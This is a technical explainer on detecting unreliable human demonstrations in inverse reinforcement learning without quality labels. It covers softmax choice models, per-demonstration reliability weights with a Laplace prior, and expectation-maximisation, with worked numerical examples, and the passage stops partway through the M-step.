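# Detecting unreliable demonstrations during reward learning, without quality labels

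## Reward learning and what unreliable demonstrations do to it

Reward learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It is useful when a goal is easier to show than to write down. For example, a driver can demonstrate a good route across a city without being able to say how many minutes of delay a safer road is worth, and an engineer who guessed that number would probably be wrong. A reward-learning algorithm takes a record of the driver's turns and searches for the number that would explain them.

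The main family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how desirable it is. IRL is now used at a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, describes a route model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters. Barnes and colleagues fitted the model to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Nobody can check that many trips by hand for drivers who were lost, distracted or on an errand of their own.

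A demonstration is any recorded behaviour that serves as evidence about the reward. Most methods trust every demonstration equally. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) argued that a few bad demonstrations can then distort the whole reward estimate. They proposed estimating the reward and how far to trust the behaviour at the same time, without labels marking any of it as good or bad. Several later methods share that aim.

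### Rewards, policies and Q-values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models someone making a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T that give the chance of reaching each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For a taxi driver, each road segment is a state, each turn at a junction is an action, and the reward for a segment is a penalty for its travel time, danger and so on.

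A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare actions one needs their Q-values. The Q-value of action a in state s is the total reward expected after taking a and acting well from then on:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected total from s′ onward under the best policy. The best action has the highest Q-value. A turn into a slow street can have a high Q-value if the street leads straight to the bridge, so an observer cannot infer rewards from single moves.

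Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behavior. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the input to IRL as a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function, together with a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions from start to end. The output is the reward function that best explains the trajectories.

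Many reward functions explain the same behaviour perfectly, so there is no single best explanation. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it can account for any behaviour. A less trivial example assigns an arbitrary number h to each state, then adds the discounted expected h of the next state to the reward and subtracts the h of the present state. Rawat and Rust explain that this change leaves behaviour exactly the same. If the transition probabilities change, however, the original and altered reward functions predict different behaviour.

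People use IRL for two purposes, and unreliable data harm each one differently. Some want the reward function itself. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of a poker program that learns how a human opponent values money and particular hands. Zheng and colleagues want the hidden cost of each road segment, from which a city could infer road types. Others only want a policy that does the task well, a goal called apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had this goal in mind in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they discussed tasks such as driving, where the right trade-offs are hard to specify.

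Errors in the reward estimate matter less when the goal is only to learn a policy. A policy depends on which action ranks highest in each state, so an estimate can get the size of rewards badly wrong and still yield the right actions. But Arora and Doshi argue that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while a planner can compute a new policy from the old reward function. Errors in size that were harmless before the change may then matter.

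### The softmax choice model

If demonstrators always took the best action, a single missed turn would rule out the true reward function. Most of the methods discussed here therefore use the softmax choice model, which assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(αQ(s,a))

Dividing this expression by its sum over all actions available in s gives a probability. α sets how closely choices follow Q-values. Suppose two actions differ by 2 in Q-value. The demonstrator takes the better one 88% of the time with α = 1, 55% with α = 0.1, and 50% with α = 0. As α grows without limit, the probability of taking the better action approaches 1. Under this model, mistakes that lose a lot of Q-value are much rarer than mistakes that lose little. The model is also called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same form in physics.

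Economists derived the formula from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the decision maker always chooses the best action, but the observer cannot see part of what makes an action attractive at the time. If that hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution (a standard model of extreme values), the choices look like softmax choices to the observer. An apparent error in the data may therefore be a real mistake, or the demonstrator may have had a good reason that was not recorded.

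Taking logarithms gives the relation that makes the model easy to work with. For two actions a and b in the same state,

ln[P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = α · [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

For a given α, how often people choose one action over another thus determines the gap between the two Q-values. These frequencies don't determine α itself, because doubling α and halving every Q-value leaves them unchanged.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to prefer this model. It proves that softmax choice tolerates many kinds of wrong assumption about how the demonstrator's policy arises, whereas the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none. This advantage is limited here because a single α for the whole data set still assumes that every demonstrator is equally careful.

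### Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL

Bayesian IRL, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, treats each recorded action as evidence about the reward function. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what one believes before seeing any behaviour. Someone with no idea might use a uniform prior, and someone who expects most states to carry negligible reward might use one that peaks at zero. The method multiplies the prior by the softmax probability of every recorded action:

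P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ; α, R)

The product on the right assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, so earlier choices do not alter later ones. The mean of the resulting distribution is hard to calculate exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the distribution with a random walk through reward functions, updating the optimal policy only when a step changes it. The mean of the samples estimates the reward function with the least expected squared error, and the optimal policy for that mean reward is also the best choice for someone who only wants a policy. Their method uses a single α to represent confidence in the expert, whereas Robust Bayesian IRL, by Zheng and colleagues, gives each demonstrated action its own α.

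*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL for modelling taxi routes. The method scores whole trajectories instead of single actions. It describes a trajectory ζ by feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and takes the reward to be their weighted sum, θ·f(ζ). Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, and the method picks the one with the greatest entropy because it adds no preference beyond what those averages require. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this gives P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f(ζ)). If three routes between two places are equally good and two of them share their first step, maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third of the probability, while a softmax over actions splits evenly at the first junction and gives the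 routes 50%, 25% and 25%. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own trajectories, lowers it if the feature is less common, and stops when the averages match. Every demonstration counts equally in that average, so the learned behaviour matches the average demonstrator, however good or bad that average is.

In their plain form, both methods are noise-unaware, meaning they treat all demonstrations as equally trustworthy. They allow for mistakes, but assume that every demonstrator makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate.

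### Four ways a demonstration can mislead

Random slips are the mildest problem. A driver misses a turning, another brakes late and takes the next exit. Such errors fall in different places for different people, and the softmax model already allows for them, at least roughly. (Roughly, because a real slip may be as likely to cost ten minutes as ten seconds, and the model says otherwise.)

A shared bias is a mistake that all demonstrators make in the same situation. For example, all the drivers might avoid a street because they wrongly believe it is closed. More data will not expose the error, since each new trajectory repeats it, and an observer who sees only the routes will mistake the avoidance for a preference. One response is to build a better model of how people err, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews such attempts. Some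 researchers specify knowledge of human behaviour by hand, and others try to learn the behavioural model from data. One empirical study learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical challenges.

In other datasets, most demonstrations are nearly optimal and a few are badly wrong from beginning to end. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern sparse noise and expect it wherever nobody has filtered the demonstrators by hand. The contamination rate is the share of demonstrations that are unreliable. Because the good demonstrations agree with one another, an algorithm can compare the outliers with them, which it can't do when the demonstrations share a bias.

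In the last case, the demonstrator is pursuing another goal. A taxi driver who takes a longer route to raise the fare may be driving very skilfully. His route is noise only relative to the reward function the observer hopes to learn.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear, as the taxi example of Zheng and colleagues shows. In their description, a new driver optimises a different reward function because he is partly wrong about the road costs, while a fraudulent driver knows the right costs and deliberately departs from the best route. The same recorded turns fit equally well with saying that the new driver has the right aim but the wrong facts, and that the fraudulent driver is optimising his income.

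Sensor noise is a separate problem from unreliable behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) have one robot learn the habits of another that patrols a corridor. The learner has to stay out of sight, so it relies mostly on sound. The loudness of the patroller's movement roughly indicates its position and heading. Because the problem is a poor record of good behaviour, the remedy is a model of the microphone. From here on, this report assumes that the record is accurate but the behaviour may be unreliable.

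### Quality labels from outside

One way to deal with bad demonstrations is to have someone identify them. An external quality label is any outside information about how good a demonstration is, and methods that need such labels require different kinds.

A confidence score attaches a number to each demonstration. For example, an instructor at a taxi firm might give one trip 0.9 and another 0.3. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a similar input, a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Its guarantees hold if the declared limits are true upper bounds. If one is too tight, the method can discard the true reward function.

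A ranking requires less information, since it records only that trip 3 was better than trip 7, not how much better. Ranking-based methods fit a reward function that gives higher totals to the trajectories ranked higher. Kim and colleagues point out that these methods fail when there is no strict preference, for instance when two demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

Other methods need some demonstrations that are known to come from an expert. Poiani and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, use suboptimal demonstrators to narrow down the possible reward functions, but assume that an optimal demonstrator is also available. In the taxi case, the firm would have to vouch for at least one driver.

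An algorithm can use demonstrations marked as failures, such as trips that ended at the wrong address, to learn which behaviour the reward function should not favour. This can reduce the ambiguity in the reward.

Cleaning the data by hand is also a form of quality labelling, though papers tend to mention it only in passing. Before fitting anything, Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of about 13,000 taxi trips in Pittsburgh as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, so someone had to decide beforehand what a bad trip looks like. All these kinds of labels take time to produce and can be wrong. A method that estimates reliability from the behaviour alone avoids both problems, but it has to rely on assumptions about how good and bad behaviour differ.

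### Ten trajectories and two estimates

A small artificial example shows how one bad demonstrator affects the estimate. Ten people each choose between A and B ten times, with α = 1. The options are the same each time and no choice affects later ones, so the difference in Q-value between A and B equals the difference in reward.

| Trajectories | A chosen, each | B chosen, each | A, total | B, total |
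|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 36 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All 10 | | | 86 | 14 |

Write g for the gap Q(A) − Q(B). Under the softmax model the probability of choosing A is p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and the log-likelihood of the data is 86 ln p + 14 ln(1 − p). It is largest when p equals the observed share of A, which is 0.86. The log-odds relation then gives

g = ln(86/14) ≈ 1.8

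Leave out the tenth trajectory and 86 choices of A stand against 4 of B, so that

g = ln(86/4) ≈ 3.1

One person in ten has cut the estimated gap by about 40%. The contamination rate is only 10%, but that person's trajectory contains ten of the fourteen choices of B, and those few choices lower the estimate.

Someone who only wants a policy loses nothing here, because A is better on both estimates. It would take nine such trajectories against the nine good ones to make B look preferable. But if a new charge worth 2.5 in the same units were added to A, B would be better under the estimate of 1.8, while A would still be better under the estimate of 3.1. The error, which had no effect on the policy before, would then lead to a wrong decision.

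Strict filtering can also discard useful information. If an analyst also removed the four trajectories that contain one slip each, 50 choices of A and none of B would remain. The best-fitting gap would then be infinite, and any finite answer would come from the prior. The occasional slips show how much better A is, so a robust method ought to keep them while discounting the tenth trajectory.

The data contain a signal that such a method could detect. With the gap that fits the other nine people, the chance of ten Bs is about 3 in 100 trillion, and even with the contaminated estimate of 1.8 it is only about 3 in a billion. The tenth trajectory therefore stands out without a label, although the calculation does not show why that person chose as they did. Pure carelessness would produce ten Bs about once in a thousand trajectories, while a person who likes B would produce them all the time.

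### A student experiment with three kinds of noise

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards from Noisy Demonstrations*, Perdikis (2023) used plain maximum-entropy IRL to test how much this matters in a sequential task, where the algorithm has to recover rewards for many states at once. The agent starts in one corner of a 5×5 grid, can move in four directions, and has to reach the opposite corner.

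Perdikis first generated 200 trajectories from the optimal policy and recovered a reference reward function from them. He or she then recovered a second reward function from 200 noisy trajectories and compared the two. The thesis reports 100 repetitions for each kind of noise. For random slips, the agent took a random action with probability p at every step. For a shared bias, Perdikis reset the policy's probabilities for randomly selected state-action pairs to 0.25, rescaled, and generated all 200 trajectories from the distorted policy. For sparse noise, a fraction q of the trajectories were anomalous, and in those the agent took a wrong action with probability 0.5 at each step.

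The first main measure was reward deviation, the average difference between the recovered and reference reward functions, as a percentage. The second was whether an agent that follows the recovered reward function reaches the goal.

| Noise | Highest level | Largest reward deviation | Failures to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | p = 0.8 | 120% | none below p = 0.7; 2 of 100 at 0.7; 17 of 100 at 0.8 |
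| Shared bias | p = 0.4 | about 35% | some already at p = 0.05, rising from 0.15 |
| Sparse noise | q = 0.8 | just above 60% | none |

Perdikis concludes that maximum-entropy IRL is resilient to sparse noise, and that it is enough for 20% of the trajectories to be optimal. This holds for the policy, but it is too generous for anyone who wants the reward function itself, since a deviation of 60% is large. The design of the experiment largely explains the result for the policy. Even the anomalous trajectories take a best action at about half of their steps, more often than they take any single wrong one, so they are still partly good demonstrations. The tenth person in the example above, who chooses B every time, is a much harsher case, and Perdikis suggests trying larger errors before drawing firm conclusions.

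A shared bias produced the smallest deviation in reward but the most worrying failures, at noise levels where random slips did not harm the policy. The failures may be partly because all 200 trajectories in a run contain the same distortion in the same cells, so averaging over them cannot cancel it. The mismatch between the small reward deviation and the policy failures is easier to explain. Arora and Doshi warn that two reward functions that differ for only a few state-action pairs can still lead to very different behaviour. They therefore prefer to compare how much true reward the resulting policies earn.

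This small student study used one tiny grid, one algorithm and only simulated demonstrators. The noise levels mean different things for the three kinds, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The algorithm also weighted all 200 trajectories equally, so the thesis cannot show how much it would have helped to look for the bad ones.

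## A hidden reliability for each demonstration

To discount the tenth person in the earlier example, a method has to treat that person differently from the other nine. Bayesian IRL cannot do this because it uses a single α for all ten people. Changing α only rescales the estimated gap and leaves the tenth person with as much influence as before.

Ramachandran and Amir treat α as a fixed parameter for simplicity, though they knew it is uncertain and concede in a footnote that the probabilities should depend on it too. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to choose α. The paper tested wrong choices in grid worlds, with simulated demonstrators ranging from random to optimal and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when α was set for a less careful expert than the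 real one. The paper leaves estimating α from the data to future work.

In 2014, Zheng and colleagues had already proposed a more ambitious model in which every demonstrated action has its own unknown α between 0 and 1. The algorithm infers all of these values along with the reward function.

### An earlier approach: inferring the ideal trajectory

*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) had earlier tried to recover good behaviour from several imperfect demonstrations, using an expert pilot's flights of a remote-controlled helicopter. Even an expert can't fly an aerobatic manoeuvre perfectly, but he tends to make different errors on each attempt, so the attempts together may contain enough information to reconstruct the flight he intended.

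Averaging the attempts moment by moment does not work. They run at different speeds, and the average path may be one that no helicopter could fly. Coates and colleagues therefore assumed a hidden ideal trajectory that roughly obeys the helicopter's dynamics, and treated each attempt as a noisy copy of it, stretched or compressed in time:

observed state = ideal state at the matching moment + slow drift + Gaussian noise

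Their algorithm alternates between estimating the ideal trajectory and lining up the attempts with it. Hand-written trajectories had repeatedly failed to produce a "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. With the algorithm, the helicopter succeeded on the first try. It also flew the manoeuvre better than the pilot had.

The output is a trajectory, however, which doesn't show what the pilot was trading off. Getting a reward function takes a further step, and Arora and Doshi describe applying apprenticeship learning to the cleaned-up trajectories. The method also has no reliability weight. Each attempt has its own timing and drift, but all share the same noise level. This is reasonable for one pilot whose errors scatter around a common aim. If a recording of someone else flying a different manoeuvre got into the data, it would pull the ideal trajectory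 towards it as strongly as any other attempt.

### How α works as a weight

In the model of Zheng and colleagues, the softmax formula stays the same except that α now belongs to one demonstration. The logarithm of the probability of action a in state s is

ln P(a|s) = αQ(s,a) − ln Σ exp(αQ(s,b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. To see how much influence the action has on the reward estimate, differentiate with respect to the reward R(x) of some state x:

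∂ ln P(a|s) / ∂R(x) = α · [∂Q(s,a)/∂R(x) − Σ P(b|s) · ∂Q(s,b)/∂R(x)]

The derivative of a Q-value with respect to R(x) is the expected number of visits to x after that action, with later visits discounted. The bracket therefore compares how often the chosen action leads to x with how often the model's average action does. If a driver turns towards the bridge when most turns lead away from it, his choice raises the estimated reward of the bridge. The α in front scales this effect, so at α = 0 the action doesn't change any reward estimate.

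Suppose A's Q-value is 3 higher than B's. With α = 1, a choice of B pushes the estimated gap down with a strength of 0.95, while a choice of A pushes it up with a strength of only 0.05, because the model already gives A a high probability. It therefore takes about twenty choices of A to balance one choice of B. If the choice of B has α = 0.1 instead, its push falls to 0.06, and a single choice of A with α = 1 nearly balances it.

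The same formula shows which way the data push α:

∂ ln P(a|s) / ∂α = Q(s,a) − Σ P(b|s) · Q(s,b)

A larger α fits better when the chosen action has a higher Q-value than the model's average action, and a smaller α fits better when it has a lower one. This comparison doesn't require labeling the action as good or bad, but it does require Q-values, which come from a reward function the algorithm is still learning.

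The data alone would push α too far. With two actions, the best-fitting α is always 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse one. An algorithm that simply took these values would trust every A and ignore every B. No evidence would then remain to limit the gap, and the estimate would grow without end. The model therefore needs a prior on α, and it averages over the possible values:

P(a|s; R) = ∫ P(a|s; α, R) · P(α) dα

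Statisticians have used a related method outside IRL. *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting* (2016) raises the likelihood of each observation to the power of a hidden weight, so a weight near zero flattens the likelihood. If one applied this to recorded choices, whose probabilities are all below 1, lowering a weight would always make the data look more likely, and only the prior would keep all the weights from falling to zero. In the softmax model, lowering α does not always make the data look more likely, because α = 0 gives each of n actions a probability of just 1/n, and a larger α makes a good action more probable than that. Good actions are therefore evidence for a larger α, whatever the prior.

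The upper limit of 1 also helps to set the scale of the rewards, since only the product of α and the Q-values affects behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the coefficient in similar models of human judgements can't be determined without a reward function for calibration. Zheng and colleagues instead assume that most demonstrations have an α near 1, so the reliable majority sets the unit of reward. The same α can still produce different behaviour in different tasks. At α = 0.1, a demonstrator chooses almost at random between two actions whose Q-values differ by 2, but picks the better one 95% of the time if they differ by 30.

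### A prior for sparse noise

Under sparse noise, most values of α should be close to 1 and a few close to 0. The prior should therefore draw fairly high values towards 1 without making very low values too improbable. Zheng and colleagues say that it is hard to find a well-known distribution between 0 and 1 with this property, so they introduce a new variable γ:

α = exp(−γ²)

When γ = 0 the demonstration is fully reliable, and as γ moves away from 0 in either direction α falls towards 0. An α of 0.9 corresponds to γ = ±0.32, and an α of 0.1 to γ = ±1.52. The sign of γ has no meaning. The change of variable lets them use a standard distribution centred on 0, and they choose the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails:

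P(γ) = (β/2) · exp(−β|γ|)

The designer chooses β, which sets how quickly the prior's density falls on both sides of its peak. β applies to the whole prior and is not the reliability of any demonstrator.

In the paper itself, this formula has β² in both places where β stands here. That appears to be a slip. Zheng and colleagues go on to rewrite the prior as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, for which Park and Casella (2008) give the standard identity:

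(a/2) · exp(−a|z|) = ∫ N(z; 0, s) · (a²/2) · exp(−a²s/2) ds

N(z; 0, s) is a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance s, and the integral is over all positive s. Zheng and colleagues give the variances an exponential distribution with rate β²/2, which matches the identity only if a = β. The update formula in their algorithm also contains β, not β². The difference is modest at their setting of β² = 1.5, where the printed formula would put 10% of the probability on values of α below 0.1 and the corrected one puts 16% there.

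To find out whether the long tail matters, they also built a version with a Gaussian prior on γ. They gave it the same density as the Laplace prior at γ = 0, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.65. Translated back into α, the two priors look like this:

| Value of α | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 33% | 38% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 52% | 60% |
| below 0.1 | 16% | 2% |
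| below 0.01 (part of the row above) | 7% | 0.1% |
| Average α | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The priors differ mainly for very unreliable demonstrations. As α approaches 0, its density falls to zero under this Gaussian but grows without limit under the Laplace prior, where the long tail in γ becomes a second peak at α = 0.

The Laplace prior only loosely matches the assumption of sparse noise, under which most demonstrations are almost fully reliable. It puts just a third of its probability above 0.9 and about half on middling values. A Beta distribution with both parameters below 1 also has peaks at 0 and 1, and it needs no change of variable. Ramachandran and Amir had already suggested a two-peaked Beta prior for rewards, and Bayesian data reweighting offers Beta priors for its weights. However, the Laplace prior can be written as a mixture of Gaussians, which makes the later calculations easier.

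The Laplace prior is also common in sparse regression, where statisticians have criticised its tails as too light. The horseshoe prior, one of the alternatives they have proposed, has an infinitely high peak at zero and much heavier tails. It might suit sparse noise better, because it could hold most demonstrations closer to full reliability and still allow a few to be worthless.

### What the long tail changes

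The algorithm combines the prior with the observed behaviour to get a posterior, the distribution of γ given that behaviour. For an action that clearly departs from the best policy, the likelihood is lowest at γ = 0 and rises as γ moves away from 0. The prior falls as γ moves away from 0, so the posterior depends on which of the two changes faster.

When the gap is 3, a single choice of B has probability 0.047 if α = 1 and 0.5 if α = 0, so distrusting it can improve the fit by a factor of at most 10.5. At γ = 2, where α is about 0.02, the Laplace prior density is a twelfth of its value at γ = 0, and the Gaussian density is less than a hundredth of its value at γ = 0. The better fit almost makes up for the Laplace penalty but not for the Gaussian one. The Gaussian version therefore still gives the bad action considerable weight, so that action can still distort the reward.

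The table below gives the average α after seeing different behaviour, assuming the gap is known to be 3 and all the choices in a row share one α.

| Behaviour | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| One A | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| One B | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Ten As | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nine As and one B | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ten Bs | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The prior's tail makes a large difference after a single bad choice, but after ten in a row both priors lead to nearly the same conclusion, because the evidence is strong enough to overcome even the Gaussian penalty. In the example with ten people, if the other nine keep α = 1 and the tenth gets the average α from the last row, the estimated gap is about 3.0 with either prior. It is 1.8 when everyone counts equally and 3.1 without the tenth person. Most of the improvement in this case therefore comes from having a separate α rather than from the shape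 of the prior.

The comparison also depends on the width of the Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 1, it would put 13% of its probability below 0.1, nearly as much as the Laplace prior, but only 25% above 0.9. A Gaussian can give more probability to very bad demonstrations only by giving less to very good ones, a trade-off that is less severe with the Laplace prior.

Zheng and colleagues add a further setting, a penalty factor η that multiplies the logarithm of the prior:

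ln P(a|s; γ, R) + η · ln P(γ)

For the Laplace prior, this has the same effect as replacing β with ηβ. With the paper's choice of η = 0.5, the prior would put 39% of its probability on α below 0.1 and 18% on α above 0.9, and the mean of α would be 0.40. Taken literally, this prior implies that unreliable behaviour is common, which is hard to reconcile with sparse noise.

The algorithm itself leaves the prior unchanged and instead raises the likelihood to the power 1/η, so with η = 0.5 each action counts as if it had occurred twice. The two forms, which Zheng and colleagues describe as equivalent, have the same most probable γ, but the second gives a narrower posterior, so the average α, which the algorithm uses as the weight, can differ between them. Both forms give the observed behaviour more influence relative to the prior, so a clearly bad demonstration loses its weight sooner.

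### Why α never becomes negative

Because α = exp(−γ²) is always positive, the lowest value the model of Zheng and colleagues can give a demonstration is close to zero, which treats its choices as random. This describes someone who deliberately does the wrong thing poorly. Random choice hardly ever produces ten Bs in a row, but if the gap is 3, a person with α = −1, who prefers worse actions as strongly as a reliable person prefers better ones, would produce them 62% of the time. A model that allowed negative values could treat each B as evidence that A is better, while this one can only ignore the behaviour.

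Some methods for combining labels from several people allow the reversal. *Whose Vote Should Count More* deals with image labels from workers of unknown expertise who may be adversarial. In its model, a worker's accuracy can be negative, which means the opposite of the worker's label is more likely to be right.

Restricting α to positive values is probably sensible for taxi routes. A driver who takes a detour to raise the fare still wants to arrive, avoid traffic jams and keep the passenger from complaining, so reversing his choices would make some good roads look bad. Negative values would also create an ambiguity, since reversing the sign of every reward and every α leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Choosing between the two explanations would then require a prior belief that most people are trying to do well. Without negative values, however, the model learns nothing from a demonstrator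 who consistently sabotages the task.

### One α per action or one per trajectory

Zheng and colleagues define the model with one α per action, but in their grid-world tests they assign one α to each whole trajectory to make noisy trajectories easier to detect. The only other change is that the likelihood of one action becomes the product of the likelihoods of all the actions in the trajectory.

The two versions nevertheless treat mistakes differently, because a separate α for each action can preserve the useful part of a mixed demonstration. If a driver makes five good choices and then five bad ones, the best single α for the whole trip is 0, since someone choosing at random between two options would also be right about half the time. The good choices then lose most of their weight along with the bad ones. With separate values, the good choices in the example above have an average α of 0.68,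 and the bad ones 0.31.

Those two numbers also show the weakness of the finer version. It estimates each α from a single observation, so the prior has a strong influence and the bad choice keeps nearly half as much weight as the good one. When ten choices share an α, its average is 0.88 for consistently good behaviour and 0.02 for consistently bad behaviour.

Using one α per action also discounts the occasional slips that show how much better A is than B. With one α per trajectory, a person who chooses A nine times and B once has an average α of 0.78, and the slip counts nearly as much as the other nine choices. With one α per action, the slip can be explained by low reliability at that moment instead of by a limited gap between A and B. Choosing the prior carefully cannot fully remove this ambiguity.

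The effect on the estimate can be large. At a gap of 3, a person with α = 1 chooses B 5% of the time. If α is instead drawn separately for each choice from the Laplace prior with β² = 1.5, the figure rises to 19%. The nine good people in the example chose B in 4 of 90 cases. To predict so few, the finer version would need a gap of more than 10, while the ordinary softmax model fits the same choices with a gap of 3.1. The finer version would still rank A and B correctly, but it would greatly overestimate how much better A is.

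## Estimating reliability and reward in turn

An algorithm needs the reward to judge which demonstrations are reliable, but it also needs that judgment to learn the reward. If it starts by wrongly assuming that a slow street is fast, drivers who use that street look reliable, and their trips then seem to confirm the assumption.

Zheng and colleagues handle this circularity with expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting the model. Here the hidden variables are the values of α, and the model is the reward function. The E-step holds the reward fixed and estimates how reliable each demonstration is. The M-step holds those estimates fixed and refits the reward to the demonstrations, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The two steps repeat until the reward stops changing.

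Exact EM never lowers the likelihood of the observed data from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local optimum.

### EM by hand

For example, suppose each of the ten people who chose between A and B has a single α, either 1 (reliable) or 0 (random), and a 10% chance of being random before we see the choices. We can start with the gap estimated by trusting everyone, which is 1.8. At that gap, a reliable person chooses A 86% of the time. A random person produces any given sequence of ten choices with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001.

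The E-step applies Bayes' rule to each person. With L₁ for the probability of the choices if the person is reliable and L₀ for their probability if the person is random,

P(reliable | choices) = 0.9·L₁ / (0.9·L₁ + 0.1·L₀)

| Choices | L₁ | L₀ | Probability of being reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten As | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.9995 |
| Nine As and one B | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Ten Bs | 3×10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 3×10⁻⁵ |

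The M-step counts the choices again, multiplying each by the probability in the last column. This gives 85.87 choices of A and 3.99 of B, so the new gap is

g = ln(85.87/3.99) ≈ 3.07

In the second round, the tenth person's probability of being reliable drops to about 3×10⁻¹⁰, but the gap stays at 3.07 because the first round had already removed nearly all the damage. The four people who slipped once keep 99.7% of their weight, so their slips still limit the gap. The 10% figure hardly matters, since the final gap would still be about 3.1 if it were 50%.

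The result is much worse if each choice has its own α. A single B at a gap of 1.8 still has a 72% chance of being reliable, and the algorithm can't distinguish the tenth person's Bs from anyone else's slips because they are all the same action in the same state. EM then discounts every B a little and stops at a gap of 2.2, with most of the contamination still in place.

### The E-step when α can take any value

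In the full model of Zheng and colleagues, the E-step must compute each demonstration's average α from the posterior of γ under the current reward. This posterior is not a standard distribution, so the average has no closed-form formula.

Sampling from the posterior directly would be awkward because the Laplace prior has a sharp corner at γ = 0, where its slope is undefined, and for some demonstrations the posterior has both a peak and a dip on the same side of 0. Zheng and colleagues avoid both problems by writing the prior as a mixture of Gaussians. Each demonstration then has a smooth Gaussian prior on γ, but the variance of that Gaussian is a second unknown. They work with the inverse of this variance, λ, because its average has a simple formula.

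The algorithm then approximates the joint distribution of γ and λ by two separate distributions, q(γ) and q(λ), as if the two variables were independent given the data. It looks for the pair closest to the true distribution, an approach that statisticians call variational inference. The best q(γ) depends on the average of λ, and the best q(λ) on the average of γ², so the algorithm updates them in turn:

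q(γ) ∝ P(a|s; γ, R) · N(γ; 0, 1/E[λ])

E[λ] = β / √E[γ²]

These updates run in a small loop inside each E-step and adjust the width of the prior to each demonstration. With β² = 1.5, a demonstration whose typical γ is 0.3 gets a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.49, which keeps it close to full reliability. If its typical γ is 2, the standard deviation widens to 1.28. The prior therefore constrains a bad demonstration's γ less the further it moves from 0, which is how the Gaussians reproduce the long tail.

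Treating γ and λ as independent introduces a modest error. At a gap of 3, once the updates settle, the average α is about 0.28 for a single choice of B and 0.73 for a single choice of A, compared with the exact values of 0.31 and 0.68 from the last section. The approximation therefore separates good and bad choices slightly more than the evidence justifies.

The loop also needs E[γ²], which again has no formula. The algorithm estimates it by importance sampling, drawing samples from an easier distribution and weighting them to correct for the difference. Since q(γ) is symmetric, the algorithm only has to consider γ ≥ 0, where the function has a single peak. It finds the peak, fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there, and draws its samples from that Gaussian. Each sample's weight is the ratio of the true curve to the fitted one. After the loop converges, the same samples give the averages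 of α and α² that the M-step needs.

Zheng and colleagues expect most of these weights to be close to 1, which would make the sampling efficient. But the peak for a good demonstration lies at γ = 0, so half of its samples fall below 0 and get a weight of zero. This wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate, and reflecting the negative samples to the positive side would avoid the waste.

### The M-step and its bound

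The M-step has to score candidate reward functions. For one demonstration, the score is the expected log-probability of the chosen action:

E[α]·Q(s,a) − E[ln Σ exp(αQ(s,b))]

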